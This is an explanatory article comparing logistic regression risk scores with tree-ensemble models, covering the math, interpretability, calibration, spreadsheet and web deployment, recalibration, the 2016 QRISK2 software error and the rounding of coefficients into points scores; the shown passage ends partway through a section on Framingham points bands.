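# Logistic regression risk scores and black-box ensembles: interpretability, deployment and accuracy

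## What is a logistic regression risk score, and what makes an ensemble a black box?

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to experience an event, such as death after surgery, loan default or arrest after release from prison. A logistic score, built by logistic regression, multiplies each recorded fact about the person by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. A tree ensemble estimates the same probability by combining the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. Both are built from a table of past cases, with one row per person and a column recording whether the event happened. The finished logistic score may fit on an index card, while the ensemble can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

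Institutions were scoring people with points before they used statistics to set those points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, dates hand-built scoring systems to at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners for parole with points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Kiviat (2019) describes similar systems at early lenders, which gave professionals more points than laborers and home owners more than renters, and gave credit to applicants whose total passed a threshold. Historians usually identify a 1941 report by David Durand, then a doctoral student, as the first statistical treatment of lending. It analyzed installment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies, though Poon (2007) finds it unclear how far Durand's work influenced later systems. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built the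 first commercial scorecards in 1958. In medicine, risk scores came mainly from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. According to the American Society for Preventive Cardiology's statement *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment*, the study developed the first multivariable risk equations by logistic regression. One Framingham paper, *A general cardiovascular risk profile* (1976), needed only cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking history, an electrocardiogram and a test of glucose intolerance. Another, *Coronary risk prediction in adults (the Framingham Heart Study)* (1987), noted that calculators and computers could easily run the logistic formula.

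### The logistic formula

The weighted sum at the heart of the model has a name, the linear predictor. With an intercept b0, coefficients b1, b2 and so on, and predictors x1, x2 and so on, it is

L = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …

This sum can take any value, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression bridges the two by treating L as the log-odds, or logit, of the event. If the probability is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Solving for p gives the conversion:

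ln(p / (1 − p)) = L, and therefore p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A hospital readmission model with invented coefficients shows the arithmetic. The patient in the table is 70 years old, has been admitted twice before, and has diabetes and a normal level of albumin, a blood protein that often falls in serious illness.

| Term (invented model) | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
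| Intercept | −4.0 | | | −4.0 |
| Decades of age over 50 | +0.30 | 1.35 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Earlier admissions | +0.45 | 1.57 | 2 | +0.9 |
| Diabetes | +0.60 | 1.82 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Low albumin | +0.90 | 2.46 | 0 | 0 |
| **Linear predictor** | | | | **−1.9** |

The linear predictor is −1.9, which gives a risk of 1/(1 + e^1.9) = 0.130, or 13.0%. For a 50-year-old with none of the other risk factors, the linear predictor is just the intercept, and the risk is 1.8%.

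A coefficient is the change in the log-odds when its predictor rises by one unit and the other predictors stay the same. Few people think in log-odds, so researchers usually raise e to the power of the coefficient to get the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change. The tutorial *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry* reports a real model of high blood sugar in which the coefficient for each ten years of age is 0.371, so each additional decade multiplies the odds by 1.449. A family history of diabetes has a coefficient of 0.558, which multiplies the odds by 1.747.

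An odds ratio differs from a ratio of risks, though the two are easily confused. In the invented model, low albumin multiplies every patient's odds by 2.46, but it raises the 70-year-old's risk from 13.0% to 26.9% and the healthy 50-year-old's from 1.8% to 4.3%. The effect is constant in log-odds but varies in probability, which is the scale patients and doctors care about.

Anyone with a logistic regression's coefficients can check its risk calculations, and doing so can reveal discrepancies. Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, fit a model to 400 simulated patients supported after cardiac surgery by a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The model gives the log-odds of death as −1.1 + 0.05 × age, and they report a risk of about 65% for a 60-year-old. But −1.1 + 0.05 × 60 is 1.9, which converts to a risk of 87%, and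 rounding of the printed coefficients cannot explain the difference.

Software fits the coefficients to past cases by finding the values that minimize the average log loss. The loss for one person is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If the model predicts a 13% chance that a patient will return to hospital, the loss is 0.14 if the patient stays out and 2.04 if the patient returns, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Many tree ensembles minimize the same loss, and they differ from logistic regression in the shape of the formula.

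### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree replaces the weighted sum with a series of tests. For example, a tree for readmission might first separate patients with two or more earlier admissions from the rest, then split the first group by albumin level. Each patient ends in one of three leaves, and the predicted risk is the proportion of past patients in that leaf who were readmitted. Albumin therefore affects the predicted risk only for patients in the first group. A logistic score can represent this dependence, called an interaction, only if the analyst adds a term for it.

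To grow a tree, the software starts with all past patients in one group, tries the possible cut-offs on the available predictors, and keeps the split that best separates the outcomes. It then repeats this within each new group. The resulting tree is readable, so the review *Machine learning in the prediction of cancer therapy* classes a single tree as a "white-box-type algorithm". The review adds that a single tree predicts poorly on larger datasets with many features because it overfits, meaning it reproduces chance patterns in the sample as if they were real.

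Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, dealt with this by growing many trees and making them differ. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of past cases with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them. At each split, it considers only a small random group of predictors. It grows the tree to full size without pruning and repeats the process a hundred times or more. The trees then vote, and for a risk score, the probability is the share of votes or the average of the leaf proportions.

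Why should a crowd of deliberately handicapped trees do well? Breiman derived an upper bound on the forest's error of ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s measures the strength of the individual trees and ρ the average correlation between them. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, but it shows what the randomness is for: trees that err in different places cancel one another's errors. In a run on sonar data with 60 predictors, letting each split choose among more than about four of them made the trees no stronger and kept raising their correlation. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, the individual trees misclassified 33.3% of cases and the forest 24.4%. (Those trees were unpruned and randomized, so a carefully built single tree might have come closer.)

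Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, developed, builds its trees in sequence instead. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe one of the most widely used versions. For a yes-or-no outcome it works as follows:

1. Give every past patient the same starting log-odds.
2. Convert the current log-odds to probabilities, and compare each probability with the outcome, 1 or 0.
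3. Grow a small tree that groups together patients whose risks are too low, or too high, by similar amounts.
4. Add a fraction of each leaf's correction to the log-odds of the patients in it, and return to step 2.

Suppose that 200 patients all stand at a predicted 10%, and that a test for low albumin would split them into two groups of 100. In the low-albumin group 20 patients returned to hospital, and in the other group 5, where the current model expected 10 in each. Under log loss, Chen and Guestrin's formula for the value of a leaf becomes

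(observed events − expected events) / (sum of p(1 − p) + λ)

where λ is a constant that pulls the values towards zero. With λ = 1, the leaf values are 10/(9 + 1) = 1.0 and −5/(9 + 1) = −0.5. The algorithm then shrinks them, here to a tenth, so that the low-albumin patients gain 0.1 in log-odds and move from 10% to 10.9%. One tree has barely changed the prediction. The next tree starts from the new probabilities, and later ones may split on other predictors.

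The same quantities decide which split the algorithm chooses. Write G for observed minus expected events in a group and H for its sum of p(1 − p). Splitting a group into left and right parts then improves the fit by

½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ

where γ is a fixed charge for making the tree larger. For the albumin split this comes to about 5.6 before the charge. The algorithm calculates it for each candidate split and takes the highest, without looking ahead to see whether a poorer split now would permit a better one later.

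Once all the trees are built, the boosted ensemble adds the starting value and one leaf value from each tree, then converts the total to a probability with the same formula as the logistic score. The ensemble is therefore also a sum, but its terms are trees, and a single predictor may appear in hundreds of them, with a different cut-off each time and after different earlier tests.

A tree with six levels of tests has up to 63 splits and 64 leaves. An ensemble of 500 such trees therefore holds up to 31,500 splits and 32,000 leaf values, compared with five numbers in all for the invented readmission score. Ensembles of this size are ordinary; *Genomic prediction for stem rust resistance*, a study of disease in oats, used 500 boosting rounds. To score one patient by hand, a clerk would work through as many as 3,000 tests and then add 500 numbers. Each step would be trivial, but the clerk would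 learn very little about why the patient got that score rather than another.

### Too complex, or secret

Breiman called the forest a "black box" and wrote that it was "impenetrable" to simple interpretations of its mechanism. In the same year, Friedman described boosted trees as "interpretable". Breiman was referring to the workings of the forest itself, while Friedman had derived tools for summarizing a boosted model after it was built. Breiman also offered a way to summarize a forest, by ranking the predictors by how much the error grows when their values are scrambled.

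Rudin points out that people call a model a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Some models are both. Publishing a model ends the secrecy, but an ensemble with 32,000 leaf values is just as hard to follow after they are all published, although outsiders can then see which variables it uses and run tests on it.

Rudin gives COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, as an example of a model that is secret but not very complex. It takes more than 130 factors, but based on its documentation, Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. A logistic score can also be a black box because it is secret. If a vendor sold the readmission model but withheld the five numbers, a patient could not check the 13.0%, just as they could not check a forest's output.

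Such a secret would be easy to uncover. Someone who knew the model's form and could get exact probabilities for five well-chosen patients could convert them to log-odds and find the intercept and all four coefficients by subtraction. In Rudin's view, this gives a company that wants to protect a simple model a perverse incentive to make it complicated.

The logistic form doesn't guarantee that a person can follow the model, either. In *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) fit a linear regression with 100 predictors to crime data from 1,993 cities and find the result hard to interpret, although it fits well. They also describe a measure called decision complexity, the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction for a new case. For the readmission score, that number is at most five. Where to draw the line between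 five and 100 is a matter of judgment. *No silver bullet*, a paper by researchers who favor formal logical methods, objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. Rudin concedes that no all-purpose definition is possible and wants each field to set its own. That seems workable for a short score, whose whole calculation a reader can repeat, but much less workable for medium-sized models.

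### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own calculation. The table above fully explains why the 70-year-old's risk is 13.0%, because it is the calculation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method after a black box has given its output. The explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the black box.

Rudin objects that a model built to imitate a black box and explain it must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original everywhere, it could replace the original, and if it agrees nine times in ten, one explanation in ten is false. Even a copy that matches all the outputs may compute them differently. Rudin's example is the 2016 analysis of COMPAS by the news organization ProPublica, which fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies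 that because age and criminal history correlate with race, a model containing race can track the scores of a tool that never uses it. ProPublica's inference was therefore unsafe, but COMPAS may still depend on race, and while the formula stays secret, outsiders have only indirect evidence either way.

The objection is strongest against imitation models. Other methods, such as SHAP values, divide the black box's actual output among the predictors. An explanation can also be accurate about one decision without covering the whole model. Rudin's own appendix describes loan rules under which a single satisfied condition, such as four bad past trades, fully accounts for a refusal, regardless of how many other rules exist. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start, based on the further claim that this usually sacrifices little or no accuracy.

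### AUC and calibration

A risk score's accuracy has at least two parts, one of which is how well it ranks people by risk. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose two patients who returned to hospital had predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three who did not had predicted risks of 20%, 10% and 5%. There are six ways to pair a patient who returned with one who did not. The 40% patient outranks all three patients who did not return and the 15% patient outranks two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

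The other part is calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 20% and 20 of them return to hospital, the score is well calibrated for that group. If every prediction were halved, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but those 100 patients would have a predicted risk of 10% while 20 of them still returned. This wouldn't matter to a hospital that only wants to phone its fifty riskiest patients, but a doctor who tells patients their risk, or treats everyone above 15%, would make mistakes.

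The two measures can favor different models on the same data. *AI-Derived Reproductive Phenotypes and Explainable ML for Concurrent Early Multimorbidity* (Adetunji, 2026) compared logistic regression with XGBoost on survey records from 1,602 American women aged 20 to 44, of whom 6.6% had at least two of five chronic conditions. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.948 on the data used for fitting, and logistic regression had 0.742. On women held back from the fitting, the AUCs fell to 0.766 and 0.667, which is why only results on new cases count. XGBoost still ranked the women better, but its predicted risks differed from the observed risks by an average of 11.3 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for logistic regression. Its average error was larger than the 6.6% prevalence, which makes its predicted probabilities close to useless.

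XGBoost's ranking advantage is uncertain, because only 106 women in the whole sample had the outcome and the confidence intervals for the two AUCs overlap (0.683 to 0.848 for XGBoost and 0.562 to 0.772 for logistic regression). Its poor calibration may also be easier to fix than the logistic model's weaker ranking. An analyst can rescale a model's predictions against observed outcomes without changing their order, so rescaling would leave XGBoost's AUC at 0.766 and would not raise the logistic model's 0.667.

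## How is a fitted model put into a spreadsheet, and what does an ensemble need instead?

The invented readmission model takes up eight rows of a spreadsheet. Column B holds the coefficients and column C holds one patient's values, with a 1 in the intercept's row so the formula adds the intercept unchanged.

| Row | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Term | Coefficient | Patient |
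| 2 | Intercept | −4.0 | 1 |
| 3 | Decades of age over 50 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 4 | Earlier admissions | 0.45 | 2 |
| 5 | Diabetes | 0.60 | 1 |
| 6 | Low albumin | 0.90 | 0 |
| 7 | Linear predictor | | =SUMPRODUCT(B2:B6,C2:C6) |
| 8 | Risk | | =1/(1+EXP(-C7)) |

SUMPRODUCT multiplies each coefficient by the value next to it and adds the products. For the 70-year-old it returns −1.9, which the cell below converts to a probability of 13.0%. To score a whole ward, a user gives each patient a column, writes the coefficient range as $B$2:$B$6 to keep it fixed, and copies the two formulas across. The sheet works offline, and a programmer can reproduce the calculation in a line or two of almost any language.

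A working version would let the clerk enter age in years and albumin in grams per liter. It would then calculate row 3, the decades over 50, as (age − 50)/10, and set row 6 to 1 if albumin is below 35. But spreadsheets normally treat an empty cell in a calculation as zero, so a missing entry can change the calculated risk without producing an error message. If the clerk leaves age blank, row 3 becomes −5 and the patient's calculated risk falls from 13.0% to 1.8%. If the clerk leaves albumin blank instead, the sheet records low albumin, because zero is below 35, and the risk rises to 26.9%.

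### What has to come with the coefficients

Anyone copying a model from a paper needs more than its coefficients. Researchers who report odds ratios often leave out the intercept. A reader can recover the coefficients by taking logarithms, and can then rank patients, but cannot calculate anyone's risk. Other omissions force the reader to guess, and a wrong guess can change the 70-year-old's 13.0% a great deal:

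| Detail left out | Wrong guess | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of age | Enters 20 years over 50, where the model expects 2 decades | 97.1% |
| Centering of age | Enters 7 decades of age, where the model expects decades over 50 | 40.1% |
| Coding of diabetes | Uses a hospital field in which 1 means no and 2 means yes | 21.4% |
| Unit of albumin | Applies the cut-off of 35 to a result in grams per deciliter | 26.9% |

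Some models also transform a predictor, for example by taking the logarithm of age or using a spline, which joins several curves at chosen points called knots. The reader then needs the exact transformation, including any knots. If a model divides a measurement into categories, the reader needs the cut-offs.

Zhang, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, examined 18 models from 13 reports, 11 of which used logistic regression. Sixteen of the models cut continuous predictors into categories, and ten of the reports did not describe how they handled missing data. Several models meant for use when a nurse inserts the catheter included the number of days it stayed in, so a ward could not calculate the risk at that point even with the complete formula.

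Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) cover most of these details in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models. Its 27 items apply to both regression and machine learning, though they note that machine-learning models don't usually reduce to a simple equation. In *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), they ask developers to define every predictor with its units and categories, describe any transformation, and explain what users should do when a value is unavailable. They ask for the equation of a regression model, and for the code, a saved model object or an application programming interface (API) when a model can't be written as an equation. An API lets one program send values to another and receive the prediction. They also ask for the hardware and software requirements.

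This reporting guideline doesn't require anyone to grant access. The owner of a secret model can comply by declaring it proprietary and stating any conditions for using it.

The checklist has no item for test cases with known answers, although they take little effort and help catch copying errors. Three patients would make a useful test set for the readmission model: the healthy 50-year-old at 1.8%, the 70-year-old at 13.0%, and the same 70-year-old with low albumin at 26.9%. The third is included because if someone mistypes the ranges as B2:B5 and C2:C5, the formula skips albumin but still gives the right answers for the first two. Published answers need checking too; Sidebotham and Jones, for example, printed 65% for a model that gives 87%.

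### A real score in two formulas

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Daping Orthopedics Operative Risk Scoring System*, published a score for patients aged 65 or over who have surgery for a broken hip. The user first works out two totals. The physiological score (PS) adds up ten items, such as age, hemoglobin and heart function, and the operative score (OS) adds up the type of surgery, its duration and the blood loss. Each item contributes 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. Two logistic formulas then give the log-odds of a complication and of death within 30 days:

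Complication: −5.089 − 0.114 × OS + 0.226 × PS

Death: −10.308 + 0.655 × OS + 0.201 × PS

A patient with a PS of 16 and an OS of 5 has an 11.5% risk of a complication and a 2.2% risk of death. Gong and colleagues kept the point system for items from their earlier score because clinicians knew it. They re-estimated the intercepts and coefficients on recent patients because the earlier score had come to overestimate risk as care improved.

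Because the formulas are published, a reader can enter them in a spreadsheet and check for implausible results. If the operation on this patient runs past two hours, the OS rises from 5 to 7, the predicted risk of death rises to 7.5%, and the predicted risk of a complication falls to 9.4%. A longer operation is unlikely to protect patients from complications. The death formula has a different weakness, because it is based on only 22 deaths among 1,199 patients.

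The paper also prints the two formulas of the earlier score. With the same totals, they give a 19.3% risk of death and a 2.6% risk of a complication, so the labels are probably swapped. A hospital using the new score would also find smaller gaps. The text describes four grades of surgery, but the points table has only three, and users have to estimate blood loss from a supplementary table of averages by operation and age group.

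In 400 later patients, the new score ranked patients well by their risk of complications, with an AUC of 0.878. Its AUC for death was 0.968, but that figure is based on only eight deaths. The score can still be useful despite its defects, which an outsider can find in ten minutes with a spreadsheet.

### What an ensemble needs

In practice, the developer saves a fitted ensemble as a file, and anyone who wants a prediction needs software that can load it. A worksheet could hold the 31,500 splits of a 500-tree ensemble, since Excel allows just over a million rows, and lookup formulas could trace a patient through them.

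Besides loading the model file, the user must prepare the data exactly as the developer did, with the same units, category codes and treatment of missing values. Saved models often depend on the version of the software that wrote them, and a newer version may fail to load the file or behave differently after loading it. Developers therefore record the version of every component, or ship the model in a container, a package that holds the program and everything it depends on.

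Exchange formats let a model run outside the software used to fit it, so a hospital can run a model built in Python from a system written in another language. PMML (Predictive Model Markup Language) describes a fitted model in structured text. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) began with neural networks but also covers tree ensembles. Conversion can introduce errors, though. If the converter rounds a cut-off to fewer digits, a patient whose value lies almost exactly on it may go down a different branch of the tree, so test cases matter here as much as in a spreadsheet.

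To show doctors predictions inside the patient record, a hospital usually runs the model on a server, which somebody has to keep secure and up to date. Somebody also has to keep checking that the inputs arrive in the expected form and that predicted risks still match outcomes. Logistic scores need the same checks, which are easy to forget when the model is a few cells in a spreadsheet.

Developers who share their code often leave out what others need to run it. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, list common omissions: the other software the code depends on, license terms, details of testing, and arrangements for keeping the code available. They treat sharing a model as separate from sharing code because the fitted values may be stored in a separate file, so a repository can contain all the analysis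 code without the model.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, built two models to identify depressive symptoms in patients hospitalized with chronic lung disease. One was a logistic regression with four predictors, and the other was a stacked ensemble, in which a final model combines the predictions of two others. As an example of fuller sharing, the paper's supplement contains the software versions, random seeds, tuning settings, fitted model objects and combining coefficients. The logistic model can be written as five numbers, an intercept and four coefficients. On 120 later patients, the ensemble had no advantage in AUC, scoring 0.864 against 0.866 for the logistic model.

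Ensembles have one practical advantage when data are incomplete. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that XGBoost and the similar LightGBM handle missing values natively. During fitting, XGBoost chooses a default branch at each split for patients who lack the value, so it can score a patient with no albumin result. A logistic score needs a separate rule, such as filling in the average. This also means the ensemble will keep producing risks if a laboratory feed fails and every albumin result disappears.

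### How many published models can outsiders run?

In most fields, regression models are available to outsiders more often than machine-learning models. In *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked 268 studies published in five radiology journals in 2022. They classed 73.3% of the regression models as available, compared with 11.5% of the deep-learning models (large neural networks) and 17.1% of the rest. *Prognostic risk models for incident hypertension*, a review of models for predicting high blood pressure, found that 40 of 44 studies with traditional models had made the final model available, compared with only four of 14 machine-learning studies, all four as diagrams.

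These counts overstate how many regression models are available in usable form. Lee and colleagues counted a model as available if its odds ratios were listed, but probabilities can't be calculated from odds ratios without an intercept. A deep-learning model had to come with its fitted weights, and normally with code to run it.

A stricter standard removes most of the difference. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) counted a model as usable only if an outsider could calculate an individual's risk from it. Of 167 models, 28 (17%) met this standard. Among the 106 regression models, 20 were published with the full equation, including the intercept or its equivalent, so at least 19% were usable. At most eight of the other 61 models were usable, or 13%. The advantage for regression is small, given that a whole regression model fits in a short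 table.

Other reviews also found that studies often left out what readers need to use a model. Four of the 17 studies in *Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension* gave enough information to calculate a risk, and most of the machine-learning models came without code or a model file. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for researchers, cites Reeve and colleagues' finding that 52% of published models for multiple sclerosis came without coefficients, tools or instructions. In *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*, only 17 studies (15%) shared code, and six had put their models into clinical practice.

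Even a fully printed model leaves work for the user. *Exploratory analysis of predictive models in the field of myelitis*, a review about inflammation of the spinal cord, covers 11 studies. One offered a model that the public could use directly. Another four printed all the details but left readers to rebuild the model by hand, which the reviewers call "highly cumbersome and error-prone". A logistic score is portable only if its developers print a few extra numbers, and many don't. A developer who uploads a working ensemble with its software list helps outsiders more than one who prints only eight odds ratios.

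### Cheaper web calculators

Hu and colleagues rate "deployment ease" as high for logistic regression and low for machine learning, but offer no evidence for either. By 2026, this difference had largely disappeared for web calculators. The random forest in *Machine learning-based prediction of hernia risk in peritoneal dialysis patients* runs on a free web page that returns a prediction in under a second. The page described in *Identifying past-year self-reported suicidality in outpatients with somatic symptom disorder* lets users switch between eight algorithms from a menu. The gradient-boosting model in *Early prediction of 3-month functional outcome after acute ischemic stroke* is also online, with the same data preparation as in the study, and the researchers confirmed that the page's predictions matched the original model's.

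All three teams used Shiny, a free tool for turning programs in the statistical language R into web pages. AI coding tools can now write the code for such a page from a plain description, translate a model between programming languages, and draft its tests. They also speed up work on logistic scores, but save less time because there is less work to do. Developers of logistic scores often choose a web page too. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression*, a 2026 study of chronic lung disease, presents its nine-predictor model on a Shiny page that shows each predictor's contribution to the log-odds. A doctor would need about the same effort to use any of these pages.

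An ensemble is still harder to use than a logistic regression when someone needs more than a web page. The page takes one patient at a time, so a research team testing the model on 10,000 past patients needs the model file or an API. The owner can change the model without telling anyone or stop paying for the hosting, and a hospital may not allow staff to enter patient details on an outside server. The stroke and suicidality calculators are offered for research, pending tests on outside patients, so they are evidence that publishing an ensemble has become easy, but not that hospitals can run one routinely at low cost.

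Ensembles also have no direct paper version. *Predicting orchiectomy in testicular torsion using hybrid machine learning and explainable AI* reports a boosted ensemble that predicts which patients with a twisted testicle will lose it, with an AUC of 0.923. Making a nomogram, a printed chart on which a doctor adds up points, required fitting a separate logistic regression to the same seven predictors. The regression's AUC was 0.818, so a doctor using the chart relies on a different and apparently weaker model than a colleague using a computer.

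### Adjusting a model to a new hospital

A model built in one hospital often predicts risks that are too high or too low in another, or in the same hospital some years later. Zhou and colleagues fitted their models to patients of whom 40% had depressive symptoms, but only 25% of the patients admitted in the last three months of 2025 had them. The logistic model ranked these later patients as accurately as the earlier ones, but its predicted risks no longer matched their outcomes.

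The simplest repair changes only the intercept. Using data from recent local patients, an analyst finds the number to add to everyone's log-odds so that the average predicted risk equals the observed rate. If that number is −0.5, the intercept in cell B2 changes from −4.0 to −4.5, and the 70-year-old's risk falls from 13.0% to 8.3%.

This helps when all the predictions are off in the same direction. Sometimes the high risks are too high and the low risks too low, which commonly happens when a model has overfitted its original data. The analyst then estimates two numbers:

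new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The analyst finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to the local outcomes with the old log-odds as its only predictor. A slope b below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. With a = −0.6 and b = 0.8, the 70-year-old's log-odds go from −1.9 to −2.12, a risk of 10.7%. In the spreadsheet, the analyst multiplies every coefficient by 0.8 and sets the intercept to −0.6 + 0.8 × (−4.0) = −3.8, which leaves the form of the model unchanged.

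The old log-odds in that equation need not come from a logistic regression. An analyst can convert an ensemble's probability to log-odds, apply a and b, and convert the result back, without examining the model's internals. Ease of updating is therefore a weak argument for the simple score. Unlike a logistic score, however, a random forest can return a risk of exactly 0 or 1. The log-odds are then infinite, so the analyst must first move such predictions slightly away from those limits.

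The correction keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot improve a poor ranking. It also needs testing on new patients. Zhou and colleagues tried the two-number correction as a side analysis on the same 120 patients whose data had revealed the problem, 30 of whom had depressive symptoms. That cannot show how well the corrected model would do on new patients. Anyone who adopts a correction should publish it, and the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* has an item for this. Otherwise two hospitals may use the same name for models that give different answers.

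### How simple formulas fail in use

Spreadsheets often contain errors. Raymond Panko, an information systems researcher, collected audits of working spreadsheets and laboratory experiments, and found that people typically make mistakes in a few percent of formula cells. The readmission sheet has four formulas, including those that convert age and albumin. If each had a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be about 11%. With 40 formulas, it would be about 70%. A model that needs fewer formulas is therefore safer, but it still needs testing.

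A simple medical formula can fail even in professional software. QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British general practitioners (GPs) use it to help decide whom to offer statins. It is a survival model that, like logistic regression, adds up weighted predictors. The company TPP built a QRISK2 calculator into its patient record system, SystmOne. In April 2016, TPP found that the calculator had been working from the wrong information and asked GPs to stop using it.

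The errors came from how the software read patients' records. British practices stored diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 used a different set of codes from SystmOne. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were missing from the tool before it went into SystmOne, and that others were mistranslated between the two sets. Geddes (2016), in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, explained that the errors arose when the calculator filled in its fields from the patient's record, or when a practice used the scores to search for patients. Doctors who cleared the fields and entered the values by hand got correct scores, as did anyone using QRISK2 online. Scores dating back to 2009 may have been wrong.

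The regulator, the MHRA (2016), confirmed on June 9 that TPP had fixed the calculator. It warned that some patients' scores had been too high and others' too low, but judged the overall risk to patients low. TPP put the number affected at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Tests suggested the average error was fairly small, but near a threshold a small error can change whether a patient is offered statins. National guidance recommended offering them above a ten-year risk of 10% if lifestyle changes were ineffective or unsuitable, and until 2014 the threshold had been 20%. Geddes's letter gave first priority to untreated patients whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or more, along with those with a condition that called for statins regardless of the score.

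The cleanup lasted into the following year. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), practices could claim £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient whose record they reviewed. Claims for every affected patient would have totalled about £1.7 million. Practices had until the end of October 2017 to start any treatment the reviews showed was needed.

The episode shows that a simple formula gives little protection against bad inputs, though an ensemble given the same faulty codes would have gone wrong in the same way. Test cases typed into the SystmOne calculator would have passed, because manual entry worked. To catch the fault, a tester would have had to create a complete patient record, let the software fill in the fields, and compare the score with one calculated by hand.

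## What is lost when the formula is reduced to whole-number points?

A points score can be used without software. A nurse looks up a small whole number for each fact about the patient, adds the numbers and reads the risk from a printed table. Developers usually get the numbers by rounding a regression's coefficients. Rounding changes the predictions, sometimes enough to change who gets treated.

### Dividing by a unit and rounding

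The classic method comes from the Framingham Heart Study, and the usual reference for it is Sullivan, Massaro and D'Agostino (2004), in *Presentation of multivariate data for clinical use*. The steps also appear in a set of slides by Sullivan (2004), *Lessons Learned From Cardiovascular Risk Models*:

1. Fit the regression.
2. Divide each risk factor into categories, and choose a reference category worth 0 points.
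3. Decide how much of the linear predictor one point stands for. Framingham used the increase that comes with five more years of age.
4. For each category, multiply the coefficient by the distance from the reference category, divide by the unit, and round.
5. Calculate the risk for every possible total and print the results as a table.

The readmission model's predictors are already counts and yes-or-no facts, so they don't need to be grouped into categories. If one point stands for a decade of age, the unit is 0.30.

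| Predictor | Coefficient | Divided by 0.30 | Points | Points with a unit of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of age over 50 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Earlier admissions | 0.45 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 0.60 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Low albumin | 0.90 | 3.0 | 3 | 6 |

The 70-year-old with two earlier admissions and diabetes gets 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 points. The log-odds are then −4.0 + 0.30 × 8 = −1.6, which gives a risk of 16.8%, compared with 13.0% from the original formula. If each point is worth 0.15 instead of 0.30, the same patient gets 14 points and the log-odds are −1.9, the same as in the original formula.

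The whole error comes from rounding 1.5 up to 2, which adds 0.15 too much to the log-odds for each earlier admission, so the error grows with the number of admissions. An otherwise healthy 50-year-old with five earlier admissions has a risk of 14.8% by the formula and 26.9% by the points. Rounding also changes the order of patients, because diabetes raises the log-odds more than one earlier admission does, but both now count for 2 points.

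Rounding changes a weight by at most half a unit, so a smaller unit means smaller errors but larger numbers to add. One useful way to compare scores is by the number of points that double the odds, which is ln 2 (0.693) divided by the unit. This is 2.3 points with a unit of 0.30 and 4.6 with a unit of 0.15.

Developers still make scores this way. *Pre-AF 13* (2026) presents a risk score for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Its developers divided the coefficients by the smallest one and rounded. In the readmission model, this rule gives 0.30, the unit that caused the trouble. It also makes every weight depend on the smallest coefficient, which may be poorly estimated. If the age coefficient had been estimated at 0.25, low albumin would be worth 4 points instead of 3, even though its own coefficient was unchanged. The developers of the atrial fibrillation score wanted a paper tool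 that staff could use at the bedside and perhaps memorize, and a few small numbers are an advantage for that purpose.

### What the Framingham bands did to patients

Grouping measurements into categories also causes errors. The Framingham points sheet for men in the 2001 American cholesterol guidelines approximates a survival model, the same type as QRISK2. It gives −9 points for ages 30 to 34, rising to 13 for ages 75 to 79. The points for cholesterol and smoking decrease with age.

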